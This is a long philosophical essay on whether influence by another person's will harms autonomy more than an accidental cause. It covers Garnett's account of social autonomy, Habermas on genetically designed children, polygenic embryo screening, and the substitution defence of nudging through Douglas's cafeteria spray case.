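Suppose the cousin keeps a bottle of the compound in her kitchen and never opens it. The bottle has no effect on Vera's desires, and she can revise them whenever she likes, but only because her cousin chooses to leave her alone. Some philosophers say that Vera already lacks a kind of freedom, because they think autonomy is partly a relation between people and requires independence from others' control. A leak can make Vera ill or change what she wants, but it can't take away this independence, because it has no will for her to be subject to.

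If they are right, the coffee could be worse than the leak even when both have the same effect on Vera's mind and leave her the same opportunities to change it.

### Dependence on things and on people

The idea goes back at least to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In Book Two of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, he contrasts dependence on things, which comes from nature and does no harm to freedom, with dependence on people, which comes from society and corrupts both master and slave. He says a child who is told there is no more of something he wants will accept the answer unless he suspects a lie, because people patiently bear "the necessity of things" but not the ill will of others. Rousseau therefore wants a tutor to control his pupil with physical obstacles instead of orders.

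However, the tutor sets up the obstacles. Rousseau describes a spoiled boy who insisted on going for a walk alone and whose tutor let him go, having arranged the outing with the father's consent. People remarked that he must be a naughty boy whose family had thrown him out, other children made fun of him, and a friend of the tutor's followed him and brought him home ashamed. The boy thought he had found out what happens to children who go out alone. Rousseau approves of such methods, since "there is no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of liberty". If he is right, people can depend on someone else's will while believing that they depend only on things, so resentment at taking orders can't be the only thing wrong with such dependence.

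Joseph Raz made independence one of the conditions of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, explains that for Raz an autonomous person is part-author of her life, which requires certain capacities, enough significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. If snow traps Vera in her flat all winter, she has fewer options but is no less independent, whereas if her cousin locks her in, she loses independence as well as options. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), David Enoch argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

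On Philip Pettit's republican theory, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her as he pleases, even if he never uses it. Pettit calls this domination. In *The Autonomous Life* (2014), Garnett describes a man who inherits a slave he has no interest in owning but feels under pressure not to free. The man lets the slave do largely as he likes. According to Garnett, the slave still lacks autonomy because his leeway depends on his master's inclinations.

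Domination may explain what is wrong with the unopened bottle, but it doesn't explain why the coffee would be worse than the leak. The cousin could own the same bottle in both versions and visit Vera just as often, so Vera would be equally dominated whether her desire came from the coffee or the leak. Garnett's 2014 account also treats the two cases alike, because on that account a person's autonomy depends on how difficult it is for others to subject her to their wills. Someone who is easy to manipulate lacks autonomy even if nobody tries, and someone who is very hard to manipulate can be highly autonomous even if she is manipulated once. To distinguish the coffee from the leak, we need an account of what Vera loses when her cousin actually uses her power.

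### When is a will foreign?

Garnett remarked in *Taking the self out of self-rule* (2011) that we have a reasonable idea of what it means for one person to rule another, but that it is puzzling how a person could rule herself. In later work, he avoids this puzzle by treating self-rule as the absence of rule by others, which he calls social autonomy.

He starts with what it means for A to get B to do something, which is that A tries to bring this about and succeeds. A can change B's options, for instance with a threat or an offer, or change what B wants. A lot of this is harmless. A waiter who praises the fish may get a customer to order it, but he hasn't ruled her.

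Garnett then adds a test for when the other person's will is foreign. In getting B to do something by changing what she wants, A does not subject B to his will if two things are true:

1. B is capable of understanding that A intends to get her to do it by these means.
2. If she knew this, she would not repudiate A's intention.

Influence can be non-rational without subjecting someone to another's will. A smoker who hires a hypnotist is not subject to her will when she makes him want to quit, though he would be if she also slipped in a desire to buy her book. Conversely, a religious fundamentalist may care more about keeping her faith than about evidence. If someone forces her to listen to atheist arguments and the arguments change her mind, that person has subjected her to their will, even if the arguments are good.

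The cousin could get around the test by adding a second drug that makes Vera grateful for the first. Garnett therefore requires that Vera's failure to repudiate the intention not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. We may have to apply the test again to whatever produced her attitude, but this can't go on forever, because nobody has performed infinitely many actions.

Subjection comes in degrees, which Garnett says depend on three variables:

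- **Repudiation:** how strongly the person would reject the other's intention.
- **Probability:** how much the influence raised the chance that she would do what the other intended.
- **Specificity:** how narrowly the other specified the result. Getting someone to stay in her room is more controlling than getting her to stay in the country.

Suppose Vera had a 5% chance of leaving her flat this year without the compound and has an 80% chance with it. She would be furious if she knew. Her cousin wants the flat empty but doesn't mind whether Vera moves to a cottage or a canal boat, so the cousin's aim is only fairly specific. Vera is therefore subject to her cousin's will to a considerable degree. This could remain true even if she came to love the cottage, because the test covers the means as well as the result, and she might still object to the compound. The leak raises the probability by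 the same 75 percentage points, but it involves no intention for Vera to repudiate, so she isn't subject to anyone's will.

Garnett doesn't say how to combine the three variables into a single measure, so we can compare two influences with confidence only when one is at least as controlling as the other on all three. He thinks Yaffe was almost right about tracking, but that it affects the probability variable rather than the victim's options, since people don't usually choose their motives.

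### Indoctrination High and Enlightened College

Parents and teachers also get people to do things. A mother can make her daughter put her shoes on, which controls one action, or give her an aversion to throwing food, which controls her behaviour at meals for decades. Garnett accepts that children are subject to foreign wills, often for their own good. The difficulty is that adults who act on what they learned as children seem to be subject to the wills of their parents and teachers too.

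He answers with two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High teaches its pupils a system of beliefs and values that they follow without reflection and that no new evidence can change. Enlightened College also teaches what it believes is true, but provisionally, and it gives its pupils the ability and motivation to criticise what they have learned.

The schools differ in how specific their teachers' aims are. Teachers at both want their pupils to believe what is true, but at Indoctrination High they want pupils to believe a particular list of doctrines, while at Enlightened College they want pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true. The schools also differ in how likely their graduates are to keep the beliefs they were taught. If each school teaches 50 controversial claims, a typical graduate of Indoctrination High might still hold 49 of them at forty, while a graduate of Enlightened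 College might hold 30, and her teachers could not have predicted which 30. The Enlightened College graduate is less subject to her teachers' wills even when she acts on a belief she has never revised, because she could well have given it up.

The repudiation variable explains less here than one might expect. The graduate of Indoctrination High probably wouldn't repudiate what his teachers did, since he thinks they taught him the truth. Garnett's test can disregard his approval, because the teachers produced it when he was too young to understand what they were doing. But the graduate of Enlightened College was also once too young to understand what her teachers were doing, and her approval of critical thinking also came from school.

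Repudiation matters more for arithmetic. A graduate of Enlightened College will almost certainly believe at forty that seven times eight is fifty-six, as her teachers intended. If we considered only how probable and specific that result was, her maths teacher would look like an indoctrinator. We can say he isn't one because she doesn't object to his methods and can check the answer herself.

A third sort of teacher might implant a device in pupils' brains that generates beliefs at random. Garnett says these pupils would be largely independent of their teacher's will, but crippling irrationality would make their lives terrible.

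### Parents, advertisers and a village

The table applies the variables to more familiar influences. The state programme is a government campaign that uses schools, youth clubs and television to make people loyal to the ruling party. The entries are rough, and people will disagree about some of them.

| | Would the person repudiate the intention? | Increase in probability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
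| **Parents teaching table manners** | Probably not | Large | Moderate |
| **Parents raising a child to take over the farm** | Perhaps | Often large | High |
| **Enlightened College** | Probably not | Moderate | Low |
| **Indoctrination High** | Yes, if he could judge it independently | Very large | High |
| **One advertiser** | Mildly | Usually tiny | High |
| **State programme** | Often strongly | Large | High |

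Most parents do fairly well, because they leave much open and their children later approve of much of their upbringing. The parents with the farm are more worrying, which seems right, although a daughter who is free to leave and knows what they want may be able to resist. Jürgen Habermas has a similar worry about parents who choose a child's genes. A single advertiser has a very specific aim but seldom makes much difference. The state programme is the most serious because it does badly on every variable and can remove the people who might have argued against it.

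Culture is harder to place in the table. Vera's neighbours influenced her without trying to. Suppose instead that each of 200 villagers, with no joint plan, occasionally praised her for playing alone, hoping to encourage it. Each made almost no difference, but together they might have raised her chance of wanting a solitary life from 20% to 70%. On Garnett's account she is subject to each villager's will very slightly, if at all. It isn't clear whether 200 slight subjections add up to a serious one, because he defines subjection as a relation to somebody's will and the village doesn't have a will.

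The answer changes if the villagers coordinate. A council that agreed to produce solitary children and told everyone whom to praise would be a small version of the state programme. A culture can therefore act like an impersonal cause in one decade and like a designer in the next, and most cultures contain some of both. Churches, governments and companies try to steer a culture, but usually none of them decides what it will look like as a whole.

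Garnett's account also implies that some cultures that look oppressive don't subject people to anyone's will by shaping what they want. A society that teaches girls to defer to men is one example, if nobody intends this. Copp's Mr Lonely is another, since he isn't subject to a foreign will if nobody in the cult intends the pressure on him. The 2014 account better explains the harm to these girls, because a woman who has learned to defer will find it harder to stand up to the next man who tries to control her.

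### Does Ernie lack a freedom that Bernie has?

Ernie is open-minded, so he doesn't resemble the graduate of Indoctrination High. Garnett replies that real indoctrinators make people's attitudes rigid because they can't predict what open-minded people will do. Diana can predict what Ernie will do, so she can let him revise his attitudes in the ways she has foreseen. Garnett concludes that Ernie has as little social autonomy as the indoctrinated graduate, and less freedom than he would have had if Diana had played no part in his creation.

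This also suggests why determinism makes such cases more disturbing. Diana can make Ernie's action certain in a deterministic world but only very likely in an indeterministic one, so the probability variable is higher under determinism. Determinism still doesn't reduce anyone's social autonomy in a world without such goddesses. The probability variable also distinguishes Diana from a goddess who merely foresees what Bernie will do, since foreseeing an action doesn't make it more probable.

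But Garnett's comparison with the indoctrinated graduate seems too strong. Indoctrination High aims to control what its pupils believe for the rest of their lives, whereas Mele's Diana wants one event to happen when Ernie is thirty. She can foresee whom he will marry and how he will vote, but she may not care about either. On Garnett's account, subjection depends on what she intends, so Ernie could be subject to her in one action and independent of her in everything else.

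Suppose also that Ernie learns about Diana and is delighted that a goddess went to this trouble for him. His delight comes from the character she gave him, but she may never have considered what he would think of her. In that case, she didn't subject him to her will in producing his delight, so it seems to count as his acceptance of her will, which then isn't foreign to him. Garnett's verdict holds only if Ernie would object, and Mele doesn't say whether he would.

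Garnett thinks that even if Ernie would object, it doesn't follow that he isn't responsible. He separates the claim that people like Ernie are fair targets for praise and blame from the claim that they are "paragons of agency". Compatibilists who defend the first claim often seem to be defending the second too, which makes their position harder to believe. Garnett recommends a "two-line" reply, that Ernie lacks an important freedom but may still be responsible for what he does. This lack of freedom would explain why something seems wrong with Ernie's life even to people who agree with Fischer that his makers' intentions are irrelevant to his responsibility.

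The reply is attractive because it doesn't dismiss the unease about Ernie as a mistake. But it gives us no independent reason to believe that he is responsible. It removes an obstacle for compatibilists who already have such a reason. Someone who feels sure that Ernie doesn't deserve blame can accept everything Garnett says about freedom without changing their mind.

### Is this an explanation or a new name?

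A sceptic might complain that Garnett has only renamed the difference between the coffee and the leak, because he explains when one person is subject to another's will but not why this is worse than having the same desire by accident. Brixel makes a related complaint about theories that treat freedom as the absence of coercion by other people. He argues that they can't make sense of unfreedom that no person causes, and that they don't explain how coercion makes its victim unfree.

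Garnett holds that independence from foreign wills is part of a good life, roughly as knowledge and friendship are. He points to slaves, victims of domestic abuse and members of cults, whose lives go badly partly because other people control them. These examples are persuasive, but these people often also suffer violence, fear or isolation. Even a slave whose master leaves him alone may have to watch his master's moods. Vera doesn't fear or flatter her cousin, so much of what makes domination awful is missing from her case.

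He also argues that his account explains why philosophers have associated autonomy with such different things as legal rights, confidence in one's own judgment, and critical reflection. All of them make a person harder for others to control. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, for example, a husband hides his crimes by persuading his wife that she is losing her mind, and once she no longer trusts herself she is much easier to control. Explaining what these things have in common gives his account an advantage over a list of requirements. But critical reflection and confidence in her own judgment would also help Vera deal with the leak, so their importance doesn't show that other people are a special threat to autonomy.

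We can test the idea with a case in which nobody does anything wrong. In *Autonomy as Social Independence*, Garnett (2014) describes Betty, who hides Jane's car keys because Jane is drunk. Jane objects angrily, although she would approve if she were sober. Garnett thinks Betty is probably justified but still denies Jane something significant, the power to direct herself. If so, a person can lose that power without being wronged. Now suppose that snow has buried the car instead, and Jane is just as stuck and just as angry. Over a single evening, it is hard to see what more Jane loses when Betty hides the keys.

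The idea is more convincing when it applies to a whole life. Imagine that the tutor in Rousseau's story never stopped. The boy is now forty, and the tutor has secretly arranged for him to meet the friends he would like, notice the job he would enjoy and overhear the advice he needed. His friends are sincere, and he has good reasons for his choices. Another man has had exactly the same life by luck. Many people would prefer to be the second man, even after allowing for the first man's ignorance of how his life came about. The only reason they can give may be that they don't want to live out somebody else's plan.

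That explains little, but explanations of value have to stop somewhere, and it is hard to say why friendship matters without mentioning friendship. Hardly anyone doubts the value of friendship, though, while some people wouldn't mind about the tutor. Raz suggests that we also have reason to mind because manipulation has come to express disregard or contempt for the person manipulated. But contempt is an insult, and someone can insult Vera without reducing her control over her life.

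Garnett says that a good life requires enough independence, not complete independence, and that ordinary upbringing leaves people with enough. He admits that theorists may disagree about where to set this threshold, but that isn't a serious objection, since we also think people need enough knowledge without being able to say how much. The problem is that one dose of the compound probably leaves Vera above the threshold too. Anyone who uses the threshold to excuse parents can't also say that the cousin has made Vera's life as a whole non-autonomous. They can say only that she is less independent in this one respect than she would have been with the leak.

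### Owning a desire and being independent

Natalie is not subject to anyone's will, since no agent caused the storm that turned her into a killer. If autonomy were only independence from other people, she would be as autonomous after the storm as before it. Garnett accepts conclusions of this kind. In his view, even a profoundly irrational person can live an autonomous life if others protect her and support her in pursuing her own ends, because a person who rules herself "badly or madly" still rules herself. He adds that "autonomy" can also refer to whether an action truly represents the person who performs it, which he doesn't try to explain.

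This suggests that the word covers two goods. One is ownership, which a person has when her desires and values count as her own. The other is independence, which she has when she isn't subject to other people's wills. If we measure ownership by whether she has had a fair chance to assess a major change to her values, the four standard cases come out like this:

| | Are the relevant values her or his own? | Independent of the designer's will? |
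|---|---|---|
| **Sally (psychologists)** | No | No |
| **Natalie (storm)** | No | Yes, as there is no designer |
| **Ernie (Diana)** | Yes | No, if he would object to her plan |
| **Bernie (ordinary conception)** | Yes | Yes, as there is no designer |

Only Bernie has both goods. This fits the common reaction that something is wrong in the other three cases, and it explains why no single factor accounted for all of them. It also explains the case of the pupils with random beliefs, who are independent of their teacher but don't own what they believe.

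Other philosophers draw similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as concerning "the independence and authenticity" of the desires that move a person. In *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) distinguishes non-alienation, roughly living by one's own deepest commitments, from sovereignty, roughly having the last word over one's own life. Sovereignty isn't quite the same as independence. Vera has the last word because only she decides whether she moves, but her cousin has influenced her decision.

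There is a practical reason to distinguish independence from ownership of one's values. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, objects to accounts on which a person must stand in certain social relations to be autonomous. We normally rely on autonomy to identify people whose choices we shouldn't override for their own good, and Holroyd argues that autonomy as these accounts define it can't serve this purpose. A woman whose husband dominates her might not count as autonomous, and officials could then treat her decisions about her own health as having no authority, which would subject her to their will as well as her husband's. If we distinguish the two goods, we can say that she lacks independence but still owns her values, and that others should respect her decisions.

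A critic could reply that the distinction settles the question about Vera by changing the meaning of autonomy. Autonomy was supposed to mean governing one's life by desires that count as one's own, and on that definition the coffee and the leak remain equally bad. The critic is right about ownership. But if independence has some value of its own, the cousin takes away something that the leak doesn't, whether or not we call it autonomy.

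That extra loss may be no larger than a loss of ownership. Suppose Vera has made the desire her own by painting in the country, but would still be angry to learn about the coffee. A neighbour who breathed in the leak has also moved away, but has never had a chance to ask whether solitude suits anything else she cares about. Vera is less independent than the neighbour but has more ownership of her desire. If we had to choose, many of us would prefer Vera's situation.

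## Does it matter whether a person's genes were chosen or drawn by lot?

In one version of Vera's story, she inherited her solitary temperament and nobody arranged it. Suppose instead that her parents asked a clinic for a child who would enjoy being alone. Vera has the same genes in both versions, and they affect her in the same way.

This comparison is cleaner than the coffee and the leak because the only difference left is that somebody chose. The parents don't overwrite an existing character, can't increase the dose when Vera turns twelve, and lack the foresight of the goddess Diana, who knew what Ernie would do. No clinic can provide a chosen temperament, but companies already sell predictions about embryos' height and intelligence.

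### Habermas on the grown and the made

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives the best-known argument that the choice matters. His book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) discusses "liberal eugenics", the proposal that parents should be free to choose genetic improvements for their children according to their own values. *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature* (Fenton, 2006) describes Nicholas Agar's modest version, in which parents may choose some of a child's characteristics as long as this doesn't harm the child.

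Habermas starts from an intuitive distinction between working with living processes that largely run themselves, as a farmer or doctor does, and imposing a plan on material, as a carpenter does with wood. He thinks parents who design a child treat her more as the carpenter treats the wood. If she finds out, she may begin to see her own body as something made, which could affect her in two ways.

Habermas thinks that a person whose parents chose her genes may feel that they are co-authors of her life. Other people shape us so deeply as we grow up that we need some point of reference from before they started, and he thinks the body provides it because nobody controlled how it began. If her parents chose her genes, their intentions were there from the beginning.

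She may also be unable to see herself as her parents' equal. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents. They will always owe their parents their existence, but in Habermas's view this doesn't determine what they will be like. A designer chooses some of the child's traits, and the child can never do the same to the designer. Habermas thinks people can treat one another as equals only if no one depends irreversibly on another person in this way.

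Habermas worries about the genetically designed child whose parents wanted a musician but who wants to be something else. He admits that another designed child might say "so what?", or be glad of her musical talent. Critics often accuse him of genetic determinism, though he doesn't claim that genes determine a life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they misread him by focusing on empirical conditions and on means and ends.

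### Answering back

Parents already buy violins in the hope of raising musicians, and defenders of liberal eugenics ask why genetic changes are any less legitimate than special tutors and training camps. Habermas answers that parents bring up a child by communicating with her. Even a domineering father has to address his daughter, and she can say no, even if only when she is older. As an adult, she can work out why he treated her as he did and free herself from the effects of her upbringing. But Habermas calls a genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact", because she can't argue with it.

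Some effects of upbringing are as hard to undo as genetic ones. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, cites Janet Radcliffe Richards's point that people can't reverse some characteristics that their environment caused, while medicine may be able to alter some genetic ones. Habermas discusses parents who drill a child in tennis or music before she is old enough to refuse. He replies that if the training really is irreversible and sets the course of her life, we can criticise it on the same grounds as genetic intervention. That is consistent, but it makes irreversible shaping the problem, whether parents do it through genes or training.

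To find out whether a chooser matters, we need to compare chosen genes with unchosen genes, not with upbringing. If Vera resents her temperament, she can't argue with her DNA in either case, but she can argue with her parents if they chose it. Habermas likewise says a designed child could demand to know why her parents gave her a talent for mathematics when athletic ability would have been more useful to her. He thinks parents shouldn't take on this responsibility, but some children might prefer to have someone to blame.

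He adds that once parents can choose their children's genes, everyone can regard their own genome as the result of an action or an omission. This is awkward for his main argument. If Vera can blame her parents for leaving her genes to chance, then her beginning was within their control even though they did nothing. The availability of the technology alone would then threaten the authorship of all children, designed or not.

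### Nobody chooses their own genes

John Harris, a British philosopher who thinks we have a duty to enhance our children, makes a simpler objection. In *Getting better all the time*, he points out that what other people did and failed to do helped make all of us the way we are, so such influence can't be enough to rule out autonomy or equality. Children consent neither to vaccination nor to going without an improvement their parents could have given them.

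*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) argues that a woman whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as if chance had selected them. Bostrom doesn't think leaving genes to chance shows children more respect, and says that if Mother Nature were a real parent she would be in jail. McConnell argues that the same genetic components influence a person's behaviour in the same way whether her parents chose them or they came from the usual lottery. We could truthfully tell a designed child that she is no more limited than anyone else.

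This seems right about ownership. The two Veras are equally able to reflect on their love of solitude and to resist it, and neither had earlier values for anyone to override.

Habermas could reply that the difference lies in how a designed person sees her genes. She can treat a natural limitation as a circumstance, like bad weather, but her parents' plan is another person's intention. But this makes the harm depend on what she believes. Suppose a clinic mixes up two files and tells an undesigned girl that her parents designed her, but tells a designed girl nothing. The undesigned girl may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with her parents, while the designed girl does not. Habermas declines to look for a hidden injury in a designed person who doesn't know, though he says that deceiving her raises a separate moral problem.

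He could still say that only a designed child would be correct to feel this way, since someone could reassure the other girl by finding the right file. But Harris and McConnell would say that the designed child is also wrong to conclude that she has less say in her life, even though her parents did choose her genes.

We have little evidence about how people whose genes were chosen would feel about it. Bostrom recalls false predictions from the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. That is mildly reassuring, but those children's parents weren't trying to have a particular sort of baby.

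### Traits that are useful in any life

Parents could avoid many conflicts by choosing traits that don't favour any particular career. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) discusses what Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler call general purpose means, which are useful for nearly any plan of life. Their example is a good memory. If such traits give a child more options, choosing them could even increase her autonomy.

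Habermas doubts that parents can know in advance whether a genetic trait will benefit their child. Someone who can't forget may find her memory a curse, a very intelligent child may attract envy, and even a mild disability might turn out to be an advantage. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* answers that parents are never certain about anything they do for a child. Bedtime stories could conceivably make her deeply melancholy, but it is still reasonable to read them. The paper also concedes that a few children might feel trapped in bodies that other people designed. Even if medicine could later reverse the change, they might have to wait years until they were old enough to consent.

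Habermas allows genetic treatment to prevent extreme suffering, because we can assume the future person would agree to it. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* points out that this fits badly with his claim that a person needs an uncontrolled beginning to see herself as the author of her life. A child whose doctors corrected a fatal disease when she was an embryo lacks such a beginning too, yet it is hard to believe that the cure makes her any less the author of her life. So if designing a child to be a musician is worse, the reason must be what the parents intended, not simply that they controlled how she began.

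### Editing an embryo or choosing among ten

In most of these examples, the parents change the genes of a child who would have existed anyway. They could instead create ten embryos by IVF, test them, and have a doctor transfer the one they prefer. The genes of all ten embryos were set by chance, and the parents only chose among them. McConnell quotes a geneticist in the film *Gattaca* who reassures a couple that their selected child is still them, "simply the best of you".

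Suppose Vera grew from embryo seven. If her parents had chosen embryo three, they would have had a different daughter, genetically Vera's sister. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call the puzzles this creates the non-identity problem. If her parents had edited her, Vera could complain that she would have enjoyed parties without their interference. She can't make that complaint about being selected, because without the selection she would almost certainly not have existed.

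Habermas accepts something similar in his reply to Ronald Dworkin's example of choosing a child's sex. He says a person can object to a genetic change on her own behalf only if she would have been the same person without it, though others may still criticise the choice. He objects to embryo testing because he thinks parents who create embryos on condition that they pass a test treat them as instruments. But even if he is right, this doesn't show that the child who is born has less autonomy.

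Selection also makes it harder to say that Vera is subject to her parents' wills. On Garnett's account, subjection depends partly on how much someone's influence raised the probability of the result. Choosing embryo seven raised the probability that the parents' child, whoever she turned out to be, would enjoy solitude, but not the probability that Vera would, because embryo seven had its genes before anyone tested it.

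### What embryo screening can do

Editing embryos to change traits such as height is still hypothetical. *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) recounts that in 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV, and that he later went to prison. Most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, and the paper puts the usual effect of one variant at less than about 1% of a trait's standard deviation, which for height is less than a millimetre. An editor would therefore have to change many variants at once to make a noticeable difference.

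Prospective parents can already buy screening for such traits. A laboratory adds up the small effects of an embryo's genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, which predicts a trait or the risk of a disease. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), the American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about height, body mass index and intelligence, as well as screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

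Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but adds that this doesn't prove any real benefit. If 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, parents who would otherwise have picked an embryo at random should expect to gain only about half that, or seven points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height, using the genetic scores then available. In most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest score for height wasn't the tallest. Scores have improved since then, but Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that fertility doctors and geneticists still urge parents to slow down.

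The health benefits of polygenic embryo screening are also uncertain. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) describes the screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not clinical outcomes. *PEStimate* (2026) shows that earlier models overestimated how much screening reduces disease risk because they ignored the possibility that the chosen embryo won't lead to a birth. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that fertility clinics don't offer the screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

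Such a weak influence doesn't seem to amount to control. Suppose the IQs of a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 12 points. A random embryo then has about a 20% chance of becoming a child who scores at least ten points above the couple's average. If selection raises the expected score by 2.5 points, the chance rises to about 27%, and if it raises it by seven points, to about 40%. Even then, parents who wanted a ten-point advantage would probably not get it. Intelligence also isn't a desire or a value, and a clever child can want almost anything. A strict school probably has more control over how a child lives than selection for intelligence does.

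### Expectations

The parents' expectations may affect the child more than the screening does. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. McConnell takes Habermas to mean that a talent is an opportunity whether it came from the natural lottery or from the parents' choice, but that the parents' choice also makes it an obligation. If a girl who had the highest score of ten embryos wants to leave school at sixteen, her parents may well cite that score as a reason to stay.

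If her parents bully her into staying, the bullying reduces her autonomy, and they could bully her in the same way if they thought she was naturally gifted. Nobody chose John Stuart Mill's genes, but his father gave him an extraordinarily demanding education. McConnell recounts that some of Mill's acquaintances thought of him as a "manufactured man" until they heard him discuss Wordsworth and Byron.

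A child whose parents chose her genes can't choose theirs, but this needn't make her their inferior. You can be the equal of the person who taught you to read, even though you can't teach her to read in return. The parents have no further power over the genes they chose, whereas a cousin who drugged someone and kept some of the drug could use it again. Once grown, the daughter can disagree with her parents, move away or stop speaking to them, just as other adults can.

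The choice can still affect the relationship between parents and child. Suppose Vera's parents edited her genes to make her love solitude, so that she would never marry and would stay at home to look after them. She owns her temperament as fully as a woman who got the same genes by luck, but she has good reason to be angry, because her parents shaped her for their own purposes. If they had instead selected an embryo that already had those genes, for the same reason, she could still resent the plan, but she couldn't say that it had changed her.

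## If some influence is unavoidable, does choosing it deliberately change anything?

Parents can leave a child's genes to chance, but a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and customers tend to take more of whatever is there. Likewise, a surgeon explaining a risk has to start with either the patients who survive or the patients who die. If some influence is unavoidable, it may seem harmless to choose the one that does people the most good.

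The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely heavily on this argument in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, considers it arguably their most important. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, adds that people always exercise their agency within some "choice architecture", the setting in which they choose. He thinks nudges leave that agency fully intact because they don't take away freedom of choice.

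### The substitution defence

Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the argument like this:

1. All the influences that an intervention has on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention does not wrong its targets if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have applied to those choices anyway.
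3. Therefore, the intervention does not wrong its targets.

Whether the defence applies depends largely on what counts as a different kind of influence. If Jack stacks the shelves on Tuesday instead of Jill on Wednesday, customers are influenced slightly differently, but nobody could reasonably object. If such details counted as differences in kind, the defence would never apply. Douglas therefore counts only morally relevant differences, meaning those that make the new influence more problematic than the old one.

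This makes the second premise easy to accept, since replacing an influence with one that is no worse hardly seems to wrong anyone. But it makes the first premise much harder to establish. Food has to be arranged somehow, but it doesn't follow that a deliberate arrangement is no worse than an accidental one. Someone who thinks deliberate influence is worse will reject the first premise, and the defence gives them no reason to reconsider.

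### Vegetables on the shelf and vegetables in the air

In Douglas's case Cafeteria Nudge, the staff of a university cafeteria always put the healthiest food at eye level to get customers to eat better. In Cafeteria Spray, they instead use a sprinkler system to release a safe drug that gives people who inhale it a mild desire for flavours found in vegetables. The spray is visible. Many people know that some cafeterias use measures like these, but the staff don't mention it and most customers never think about it. In both cases, some customers choose healthier food than they otherwise would.

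Although many people find the spray more troubling than the nudge, Douglas argues that it merely replaces accidental chemistry with deliberate chemistry, just as the nudge replaces an accidental arrangement of shelves with a deliberate one. Chemistry already affects what people want. The salt in a meal affects a hormone that influences thirst, early pregnancy can bring cravings, and very low blood sugar makes people hungry and impatient. Nobody arranges most of these influences. Even if airborne chemicals are a new kind of influence, a drug in the air seems no worse than the same drug in soup.

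Douglas considers two better replies, that the drug produces stronger desires than ordinary chemistry does, or that it produces desires that feel different. He answers that we can imagine a dose for which neither is true. Anyone who defends the nudge also has to treat small differences of this kind as unimportant, because nudges produce them too. If the staff had arranged the food to save time on restocking, bottled water might have ended up at eye level. Salads in that position probably attract people a little more or less strongly than water would, and in a slightly different way.

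The other reply is that the spray may violate a right to bodily integrity, because the staff use it to deliberately alter customers' bodies without going through their perception. Moving the salads doesn't do that. But philosophers usually derive this right from a deeper one, such as a right to personal autonomy, and critics say nudges infringe the deeper right too. Defenders answer that a nudge is acceptable if people know such nudges exist and can easily avoid them, and if it doesn't work by exploiting their irrationality. The spray could meet similar conditions. The government could announce that some cafeterias use it, and anyone who disliked the idea could ask the staff and eat elsewhere. Douglas thinks using the spray would still seem wrong under those conditions.

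He leaves defenders of nudging with four options:

- They can accept that a mild, well-publicised spray wrongs nobody.
- They can admit that some typical nudges do wrong people, perhaps whenever a deliberate influence replaces an accidental one.
- They can look for a morally relevant difference, most promisingly by showing that deliberate, direct influence on the body is worse than deliberate influence on motivation.
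- They can insist without argument that the spray is a different kind of influence, although intuition alone is weak support.

The spray is easier to accept as harmless if the question is about autonomy rather than wrongdoing. A mild desire for carrots is like one of Carl's induced urges to snack. The customer can resist it and judge it by values the drug hasn't touched. If she chooses the carrots, she still governs her own life, though she may reasonably object that nobody asked before drugging her.

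Vera's cousin couldn't use the same excuse. She could truthfully say that some chemical was always going to affect how much Vera liked company, but the compound permanently changed a desire that affects most of Vera's life. That is a much bigger change than a passing taste for carrots. The leak changed the desire just as much, so the excuse fails because of what the compound did, not because the cousin planned it.

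### Is a drug worse than a shelf?

Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, defends the intuition that the spray is worse. He adds other pairs of cases, stipulating that the two influences in each pair are about equally strong and have no side effects. One doctor wears a white coat because it makes patients more trusting and cooperative, while another sprays her examination room with oxytocin, a hormone that has a similar effect. One diner paints its walls red to make customers hungry, while its competitor adds a little appetite-increasing hormone to free drinks.

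The most obvious difference is that drugs enter the body. Ivanković thinks this matters, but less than people might expect. Following Douglas, he points out that we would object less to a similar spray that only stopped viral infections, so the effect on the mind seems to matter more. He also discusses a vanilla scent that makes patients more cooperative. They inhale it just as they would oxytocin, and it is hard to say why only the oxytocin would violate their bodies.

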